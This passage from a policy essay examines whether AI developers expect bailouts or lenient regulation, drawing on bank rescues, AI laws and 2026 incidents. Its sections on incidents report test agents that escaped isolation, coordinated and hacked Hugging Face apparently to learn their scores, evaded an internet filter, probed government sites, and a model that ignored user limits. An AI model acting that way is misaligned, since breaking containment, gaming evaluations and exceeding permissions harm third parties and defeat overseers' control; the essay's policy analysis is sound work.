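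The threat that owners fear most may therefore matter more than how close the company is to failing. Trout describes research by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which found that owners who mainly fear ruinous damages may take more care than society needs, while owners who mainly fear poor profits cut spending on care. A start-up that must impress investors before its money runs out is probably in the second group. Google has advertising profits to protect, so an AI disaster could cost its owners more than the AI business is worth.

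Government contracts and easy permits raise a developer's franchise value. That should make its owners more careful if they expect to lose this support after a disaster, but it gives them no added reason for care if they expect to keep it.

### Why rescuing creditors may not reassure managers

Managers make most safety decisions, and a rescue like General Motors' protects neither the chief executive's job nor the old shareholders' money. For managers who expect the same treatment, g is close to zero even if their lenders expect the state to repay every dollar.

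An expected rescue of creditors could still raise the risk by making borrowing cheaper. Trout distinguishes how much of a risky activity a company does from how carefully it does it, as a driver can drive more miles or drive less carefully. Suppose cheap credit lets a developer train 20 percent more models, each with the same small chance of causing a disaster. The yearly risk would rise by about 20 percent, although nobody has become less careful. Lenders who expect a rescue would also have less reason to ask about safety.

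Managers may take too much risk even without state protection. Suppose a chief executive owns $1 billion of shares, and releasing a model early would raise their value by 5 percent but add one percentage point to the chance that they become worthless. The executive would gain $50 million and risk an average loss of $10 million. A rescue that saved half the shares' value would reduce the average loss to $5 million, but releasing early is profitable on average with or without it.

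Managers' short tenures add to the problem. If the risk of disaster is 1 percent a year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving before one happens. Trout cites research showing that managers often resist safety spending when it conflicts with profits, and that companies find it hard to hold people responsible for very rare accidents.

In The National Memo's *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker argues that if an AI system destroyed a bank's records or took over a city's traffic lights, lawsuits would bankrupt its developer, the developer's executives might face criminal charges, and investors would probably abandon its rivals too. He reads the warnings of catastrophe from Altman, Musk and Amodei as a bid for protection from liability. Baker offers no evidence of that motive, and Amodei's September proposal was for outside evaluation and a slower pace. But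 if Baker is right about the risk to executives, a limit on liability would be worth more to them than a rescue of their companies' creditors.

The White House's help for Jensen Huang at Nvidia gives managers some reason to expect similar help. But Huang had resigned over his private conduct, and officials might be much less willing to defend a chief executive whose product had killed people.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

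Developers' decisions in 2026 allow a rough comparison of these explanations. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

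Competition best explains the change, because the new condition refers to it directly. A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival go ahead, so Anthropic could also defend the change on safety grounds. Concern for its reputation should have discouraged the change, since the company had presented itself as unusually careful. No US law required such a pledge, so fear of regulators did little to keep it in place.

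Expected state protection explains the decision poorly. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic must have drafted the policy earlier, when relations were better, but even then it was refusing the Pentagon's terms. It might still have expected relief after a catastrophe, because a government would help the victims even of a company it disliked.

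### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

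The safety decision in this case was how carefully to isolate the agents. Judgment-proofness cannot explain a mistake of this size, because even if the agents had destroyed all of Hugging Face, the damage would have been a small fraction of OpenAI's value. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Hope of a rescue is an equally implausible explanation, because the accident did not threaten OpenAI's survival.

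Hope of leniency is harder to rule out as a cause, but a comparison with Anthropic counts against it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the government in court, while OpenAI was on good terms with it. If hope of leniency were the main cause, such failures should be more common at OpenAI.

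Two companies are too few to settle the question. Both were competing to release better models, which could have made them hurry, and their engineers may have underestimated what the agents could do. Both companies had reputations to protect and reason to fear new rules, but these pressures weren't enough to prevent the failures.

### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

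OpenAI paused again in September, this time without setting an end date, after an agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that training run and then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

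Expected protection and competition both give a developer reasons to continue, so neither explains why OpenAI paused in August. At most, they might explain why the pause was short. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it the company's first model with "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, although it restricted access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Reputation is a better explanation for the pauses. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Another public failure could have frightened them, though so could a long delay. OpenAI may also have feared regulation. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, but investigations had already begun, and agents that probe government websites are likely to attract official attention. Finally, OpenAI's managers may have believed that the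 next accident would be worse.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits that users set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Such a model might delete a customer's files or spend the customer's money without permission, so commercial caution could explain the decision. Competition usually pushes developers to release sooner, but it may have encouraged OpenAI to hold back because business customers could have chosen a more reliable rival. Concern about its reputation or a regulatory response would also have favored holding back. Expected state protection clearly did not outweigh these reasons, but it might have if the fault had endangered only people who were not OpenAI's customers.

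### Evidence that could isolate the effect of protection

None of these episodes isolates the effect of expected protection, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done if it had expected no help. Protection could have been harmful even when OpenAI paused, since the company might otherwise have stopped sooner or for longer. Competition and ordinary error could have caused the failures without any expectation of protection.

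A better test would use a change in protection that affects some risks and not others. In late 2026, the White House asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, which could lead to such a change. Suppose that in the year after agencies act on the request, developers raise their spending on cybersecurity safeguards by 10 percent and on preventing biological misuse by 30 percent. If both had previously grown at the same rate, the 20-point difference would suggest that developers took less care over cybersecurity because they expected to face less liability. Researchers would have to rule out other reasons for developers to worry less about cyberattacks. They would also need safety budgets broken down by type of risk.

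Researchers could also compare companies after a court ruling or an election that made rescue less likely for one developer but not for its rivals, to see whether that developer began to test its models for longer or delay more releases. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is a poor example, because it also drove away customers and changed the company's public image.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence. Intel's board papers mentioned the benefit of a friend in the administration, and Boeing's records revealed what its engineers knew about MCAS before the crashes. A memo showing that a developer assumed federal relief when setting a safety budget would establish that expected protection had influenced at least one decision. The absence of such a memo would prove much less, because managers who expect the government to help might never write it down.

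## Whether importance brings heavier or lighter oversight

A developer that expects its importance to bring lenient treatment may be wrong. A large company can do more harm and its mistakes make the news, so importance might attract scrutiny. But it might also give the company enough bargaining power to escape rules that smaller companies have to follow.

Importance increases both the harm a company could do and its leverage over the government, and whether it gets heavier or lighter oversight depends on which grows faster. Suppose inspecting a company costs $5 million a year and prevents 1 percent of the harm it might do. Inspecting a company that might do $100 million of harm saves only $1 million, which isn't worthwhile. Inspecting a larger company that might do $10 billion of harm saves $100 million, so an agency should concentrate on that one. But suppose the larger company can threaten,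 if inspected, to delay a model that the army wants, and officials value its prompt arrival at $120 million. Inspection then costs more than it saves, and the agency leaves the company alone.

Timing also affects how heavy oversight is. Legislators often write general rules soon after a disaster, before anyone knows which company will break them. Officials enforce those rules years later, against a particular company that can argue, sue or call in favours.

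### Stricter rules for important banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, important financial companies at first faced heavier oversight. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter standards for every US bank group with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular tests of whether it could survive a severe recession. A new council of financial regulators could also designate other financial companies as systemically important, which put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

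The largest banks also have to hold extra capital. Regulators score each bank on its size, connections to other firms, lack of substitutes for its services, complexity and cross-border business. A higher score means a higher capital surcharge. In the United States the surcharge has ranged from 1 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent for JPMorgan. If a bank has $1 trillion of such assets and its surcharge rises from 3 to 3.5 percent, its owners must fund another $5 billion of those assets with their own money. The surcharge makes failure less likely and gives the bank a reason not to become more important.

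Companies tried to escape designation, which suggests that they did not see it as a valuable guarantee. General Electric's finance arm cut its assets by more than half, and the council released it in 2016. The insurer MetLife sued. In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation because the council had not estimated how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, as its own guidance called for, and had refused to consider what regulation would cost the company. The Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in 2018. By the end of that year the council had also released the insurers AIG and Prudential, leaving no company on its list.

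Congress loosened bank rules in 2018 by raising the main asset threshold for stricter oversight from $50 billion to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply some standards to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The government protected all of its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, to prevent runs on other banks. Officials therefore treated the bank as more important in the crisis than it had been under the law. The Fed concluded in its own review that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure.

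The very largest banks kept their surcharge after 2018, so the first relief went mainly to smaller banks, though the largest gained some later. In 2023 regulators proposed a large increase in the largest banks' capital requirements but dropped it after intense lobbying. In November 2025 regulators eased a borrowing limit that applied only to the biggest groups. The banks' importance therefore led to stricter rules, which lobbying and fading memories of the crisis later weakened.

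### Size and capability thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws also impose heavier duties on the most important companies, though they measure importance differently. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, according to the news site Arab48.

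California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds, and Illinois law also sets a size threshold.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 3 × 10^25 operations, which would put it in the EU's upper tier but outside California's law. Training computation doesn't measure how much a country depends on a model. Revenue is a closer measure, but a revenue threshold could exempt a young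 company with a dangerous model and few customers.

California's importance to the industry may also have weakened its law. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, noting in his message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. The law he signed a year later relied mainly on disclosure. Large developers still face more duties than small ones, but fewer than the 2024 bill would have imposed.

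### The first test of the EU's rules

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Late that month it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures. It also asked the largest developers how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports.

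The Commission then turned to the agents that had broken into other companies' systems during tests. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many such incidents had happened, which models were involved and whether any had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

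Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it applies to models on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing theirs. A Commission official answered that the act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If courts reject that reading, the most capable models could be outside the rules while their developers are still finding out what they can do.

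News reports in October described the Commission's questions as an investigation, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called them the first test of enforcement. But Virkkunen told ECO on 9 November that the Commission always starts by requesting information and could still open an investigation. By then it had collected answers but had not announced a fine. That could be an early sign of forbearance, but three months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case.

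### Suppliers that banks cannot easily replace

Under rules that took effect in January 2025, EU financial regulators have begun to oversee technology companies because banks depend on them. To decide which suppliers are critical, regulators consider how many important financial firms use a supplier, what would happen if it stopped working and how easily customers could switch. These criteria are close to those for a too-big-to-fail bank. In November 2025 regulators designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

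The regulators can inspect a designated supplier, make recommendations and fine it if it withholds information. If it ignores a recommendation, national authorities can ultimately make banks suspend their use of its service. This threat is most convincing when banks can switch to another supplier, so the regulators have the least leverage over suppliers that are hard to replace, which are also the ones that most need oversight.

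Britain adopted a similar system for important suppliers, but companies come under it only when the Treasury designates them. The rules were ready in January 2025. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies.

### Controls on who may use a model

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with additional guardrails for public use. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government it had found a jailbreak, a way around those guardrails.

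The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for its customers. It said the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government treated Anthropic more harshly than its rivals, though few rivals had a model as good at exploiting software flaws.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government agreed to let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The promise about future models could influence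 Anthropic for much longer than the controls did.

Lutnick said that the government had approved Fable in order to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Anthropic's importance may therefore have made the controls end sooner, even though the power of its models had prompted them. A smaller company might have waited longer for officials' attention. But the government may also have been satisfied with the fixes, and its dispute with Anthropic over military contracts makes it hard to see the quick approval as favouritism.

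The White House asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the model's wider release. The company said it did not think this "should become the long-term default", and Altman objected to officials choosing his customers. The White House might have been gentler because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was. However, a request was enough because there was no wide release to withdraw.

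### The voluntary accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary promises. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check those controls, hire outside auditors and have board members review the results. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

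These companies were important enough to be invited to the White House, but they came away with no enforceable duty. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, mocked the description of the accord as "morally binding" by pointing out that a company could simply stop being morally bound. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter standards, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor does have a reason to choose an undemanding one.

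On 3 December, the companies in the accord agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the month, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have board committees review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these deadlines had arrived in early December, so the accord had not yet produced any required audit. A company would not break the law by missing a deadline it had agreed to.

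The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created in October, must report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. It has also ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The order could be useful because OpenAI and Anthropic had been slow to disclose some incidents.

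### Federal inquiries

The day after the accord, a senior official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A person familiar with the inquiry said it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express. The FTC is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices and will probably look at harm to consumers from agents that escape control.

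In mid-October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had not brought a case against either company. In its application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the inquiry might be costly and force it to redesign its models. Companies list every plausible risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not strong evidence that the FTC will act.

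The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Japan's economy ministry had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted nuclear power and housed the nuclear safety agency. Still, Ferguson has said that AI companies should answer for harm their products cause, and he is investigating companies that the president has praised. An agency wholly devoted to protecting those companies would be unlikely to investigate them.

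Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent the company 16 questions and said it had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). At a hearing on 30 September, he said that AI developers should be liable for faulty products like any other manufacturer. He also announced a bill that would make companies pay for harm done by recklessly designed agents and let prosecutors charge companies that knowingly fail to restrain their agents' criminal behaviour (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The hearing ended without agreement on what Congress should do next.

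Hawley said he did not want AI companies to write their own regulations or to receive an exemption from competition law that would let them cooperate. His objection raises a third possibility besides lighter or heavier oversight, which is that important companies might accept strict rules but shape them to suit themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies were still asking for tighter rules on advanced AI at the end of November. They may sincerely want such rules, but rules that cost every developer the same amount would hurt small competitors most.

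Importance can quickly become a liability in Congress, as it did when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December. Although the White House had just helped him return to Nvidia, Republicans as well as Democrats attacked his credibility. The committee also voted, with no audible dissent, to subpoena Lutnick if he does not testify as planned, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

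### California sues its own industry

OpenAI's economic importance to California did not stop the state from suing it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. California had a strong financial reason to be lenient. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report, and about half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus.

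Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants the court to declare the company a public nuisance and order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to children and adults.

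The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court found 100,000 violations, OpenAI would owe $250 million, about 0.03 percent of its March valuation of $852 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter much more. By early December the case was only a few weeks old, so the state had shown that it was willing to sue but not that it could win.

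CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom also signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control. Two years after he vetoed the stricter bill, the industry was more important to California's budget but had also had far more visible failures, which seem to have changed the politics more than the money did.

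### Comparing the measures

In the table, "stricter" means that a company's size, reach or capability gave a government more reason to act, whether or not the measure worked.

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | What triggers it | What it restrains | Effect of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital surcharge for large banks | Binding | A score for size, connections and other features | Use of borrowed money | Stricter, though regulators later eased related rules |
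| EU tier for models with systemic risk | Binding | Training computation or designation | Unsafe development and release | Stricter |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Size thresholds, including computation and revenue | Mainly secrecy about safety and incidents | Stricter than for small developers |
| EU oversight of suppliers to finance | Binding, but recommendations are not orders | Banks' dependence on the supplier | Weak protection against failures | Stricter |
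| UK oversight of suppliers to finance | Binding after designation | A Treasury decision | Weak protection against failures | Stricter on paper |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | A reported jailbreak of a powerful model | Use by foreign nationals | Stricter at first, perhaps shorter as a result |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Voluntary | The model's capabilities | Early access | Stricter |
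| White House accord | Voluntary | An agreement with six leading companies | Unsafe behaviour by models | More attention, but no legal duty |
| FTC inquiry | Binding demands for evidence | Possible harm to consumers | Unfair or deceptive conduct | More scrutiny, result unknown |
| Senate inquiries | Voluntary without a subpoena | Incidents and public concern | Nothing directly | More scrutiny |
| California's lawsuit | Binding if the state wins | The Hugging Face attack | Testing practices and safety claims | No visible leniency |

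Most of these measures fit the prediction that importance attracts scrutiny. But the table includes only measures that governments took, and leniency often means doing nothing. A regulator that quietly decides not to inspect a developer leaves little trace. The count is therefore biased towards scrutiny and can't by itself show whether importance brings heavier or lighter oversight.

### Control over users and duties to the public

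Governments may be tightening control over who can use a model while loosening the duties that developers owe the public. A government that sees AI as a source of national power would want to keep it from rivals without slowing its own companies down. This would explain why the predictions of heavier and lighter oversight both seem partly true.

The Trump administration's actions in 2026 give this idea some support. It used binding export controls to decide who could use Anthropic's models, and asked OpenAI to let officials approve its early customers. Meanwhile, it attacked state laws that protect the public, asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, and chose a voluntary accord over new legislation. The export controls took effect immediately, while the FTC's consumer inquiry had produced only demands for evidence months after it began.

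But the administration was not consistently strict about access. It approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after less than three weeks. It also did not abandon every duty to the public, since the FTC's inquiry concerns consumers. The FTC could still quietly drop that inquiry, as it set aside its order against the writing tool Rytr.

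The evidence from Europe contradicts the idea more clearly. The EU began enforcing safety duties on the most capable models in August, and on 2 December a ban took effect on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The legislation that added the ban also postponed rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. That delay helps thousands of ordinary companies, but the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models stayed in force.

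A duty to the public can also take a product off the market, just as an export control can. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, longer than Anthropic's models were off the market in 2026. However, Italy had no leading AI company of its own to protect, and OpenAI was much smaller then.

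Who enforces the rules may explain the pattern better than the type of rule does. The White House controls export policy and sees AI companies as assets in a contest with China. The European Commission, state attorneys general and the courts do not answer to the White House, and they have been more willing to enforce duties to the public. California's lawsuit fits this explanation especially well. The state gains more from the industry than almost anyone, but voters elect its attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

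## Ways to limit rescue expectations and regulatory deference

Because of the commitment problem, a promise not to rescue a developer has little credibility once the developer is failing. A government has better options if it acts earlier, such as making a failure less harmful so it has less reason to step in, or charging developers for protection while they still have money. Regulatory leniency needs different remedies, because a regulator can be too soft on a healthy company for years.

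| Measure | What it changes | How a government could undo it in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on bailouts | Officials' legal power to help | Pass a new law |
| Losses for owners and creditors before aid | Who pays first | Use an exception or a different law |
| Wind-down plan with its own money | The harm a failure does | It could ignore the plan, but would have less reason to |
| Several suppliers | The harm a failure does | Nothing to undo, if the second supplier is ready |
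| Compulsory insurance | What risk costs a developer beforehand | Pay for losses above the cover, but developers have already paid premiums |
| Risk-priced indemnity | What risk costs a developer beforehand | Cut future fees, but not those already paid |
| Separate safety regulator | Officials' reasons to be lenient | Put pressure on the regulator's leaders |
| No regulation by agencies that hold shares | Officials' reasons to be lenient | Suspend the rule |

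### Bans on bailouts

On 29 October 2026 Greg Casar, Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies. According to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), the resolution would not have the force of law, and Senator Adam Schiff planned a Senate version. The draft text by Casar (2026) opposes emergency loans, new capital and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms that lent to them. It also calls for executives who took excessive risks to return their gains.

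Congress has tried a binding ban on rescues before. In 2008 the Treasury used an emergency fund to guarantee money market funds, where people keep cash much as they do in a bank, and Congress then barred it from doing so again. When investors fled these funds in March 2020, Congress suspended the ban within weeks. The Treasury did not need to guarantee the funds again, because the Federal Reserve lent money to banks that bought the funds' assets.

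A ban can still slow officials down, because they would have to win a vote in Congress instead of arranging a rescue over a weekend. That might deter small favours that few members would defend in public. But passing a ban would be hard. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto.

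The word "insolvent" is a weak point in the resolution. The Fed is already barred from lending to insolvent borrowers, so the argument in a crisis would be about which companies are insolvent. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report, predicts that AI companies will claim to be solvent but short of cash. It proposes judging their solvency by valuing their assets at that day's market prices. That test is hard to cheat, but a solvent company could fail it in a panic, when assets sell for less than they are worth.

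A broad ban could also block inexpensive help, such as a small government loan to keep a model running during bankruptcy. Casar's text might rule out such a loan because it opposes special assistance to sustain an insolvent company's operations. A narrow ban that covers only rescues of insolvent companies would still allow tax credits, government investments and help with foreign sales. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that these already amount to a bailout.

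### Losses for owners and creditors before any aid

Since 2016, EU law has generally required a failing bank's owners and creditors to absorb losses equal to at least 8 percent of its liabilities before a government can put in capital. Under the same rule, investors in a developer with $60 billion of liabilities would lose at least $4.8 billion before taxpayers paid anything.

Italy avoided the rule in 2017 by winding up two failed banks in the Veneto region under national insolvency law. It spent about €4.8 billion in cash and protected the banks' senior bondholders. Switzerland was tougher on some of Credit Suisse's investors in 2023, cancelling 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, although the bank's shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

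Losses are easier to impose on lenders if they don't depend on an official's decision. A developer could issue $10 billion of bonds that automatically turn into shares when its cash falls below three months of spending. Lenders would charge higher interest on these bonds and have a reason to watch the company closely.

Refusing a rescue would be difficult because some of the people who lost money would be sympathetic. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *After the AI Crash* that private credit funds invest money from pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts. If losses on one developer's debt made these funds stop lending to others, officials would want to protect the funds. Ramzanali opposes a bailout but says that if the government gives companies relief, the public should get something in return, such as shares.

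### Wind-down plans

A wind-down plan sets out how a company would close or shrink without cutting off the people who depend on it. Large US banks have had to write such plans since the 2008 crisis. In 2016 regulators judged the plans of five of the eight biggest banks not credible, so a first draft may not be much use.

The British company Carillion is a closer comparison to a frontier AI developer than a bank is. It cleaned hospitals, served school meals and maintained prisons. When it collapsed in January 2018, it had more than 400 public contracts and only £29 million in cash. The government refused to bail it out, but paid to keep its services going while other suppliers took over. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, estimated the cost at £148 million. Shareholders lost everything and lenders lost heavily. The government then began asking its critical suppliers for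 wind-down plans.

Carillion's cleaners and cooks could do the same work in the same building for a new employer. A developer's engineers are fewer and could leave for rivals within days, and the model stops if nobody pays the data centre. A plan for a developer would therefore need at least the following:

- An independent trustee holds a secure copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can release them only to approved operators.
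- A data-centre owner agrees in advance to keep supplying enough computing for essential customers.
- A few hundred named staff receive bonuses if they stay until the work is finished.
- The money for all this sits in a trust that the developer's other creditors cannot touch.

US nuclear operators already use such trusts to save for dismantling their plants. The Californian utility PG&E had set aside money this way for its Diablo Canyon plant before it went bankrupt in 2019.

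Customers could insist on a plan before signing a contract. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling frontier AI, warns that contracts are weakest when they are most needed, because a developer under pressure can withdraw or restructure. The paper says insurers, cloud providers and customers can hold willing developers to supervision, but supervising unwilling ones will require a statute. A bankrupt developer can also abandon contracts that cost it too much. An agency that already has a copy of the model would then be safer than a hospital that rents access over the internet.

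### A developer runs out of cash

Suppose a developer earns $400 million a month and spends $900 million. New investors refuse to cover the difference, and the developer has $250 million left, enough for about two weeks. Hospitals use its model to summarise patients' records, and two federal agencies use it to process benefit claims.

Without a plan, the developer might switch off the model with little warning. Under the plan, it files for bankruptcy, stops training new models, closes its free service, gives up four-fifths of its computers and keeps 500 staff. Its income falls sharply because most other customers soon move to rivals.

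| Monthly figures | Before the failure | During the wind-down |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $700 million | $140 million |
| Staff and other costs | $200 million | $60 million |
| Income from customers | $400 million | $80 million |
| Shortfall | $500 million | $120 million |

Six months of this would cost $720 million, which the trust would need to hold from the start. Keeping the whole company going for the same period would cost $3 billion, even if every customer stayed. The developer's owners and lenders would get none of the $720 million.

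The hospitals use the first three months to test a rival's model on old records, and then run both models side by side before switching. The agencies do the same, but may have to wait for security clearance. If clearance took 18 months, as it did for Anthropic, the shortfall would grow to almost $2.2 billion. At the end, the trustee sells the weights to an approved buyer or destroys them.

The developer could save money by offering an older model that is cheaper to run. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on withdrawing dangerous models, recommends substituting an older model in safety-critical cases, because applications built on a model can break when it is withdrawn. If the older model needed half as much computing, six months would cost only $300 million. But hospitals would have to test it beforehand because it might make different mistakes.

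A plan like this makes it more believable that officials will refuse to rescue the developer, because they can protect patients without paying its creditors. The plan would work less well if several developers failed together, because rivals could not then take on the customers and the data centre's owner might be bankrupt too. Extra copies of the weights would also give thieves more targets.

### Buying from several suppliers

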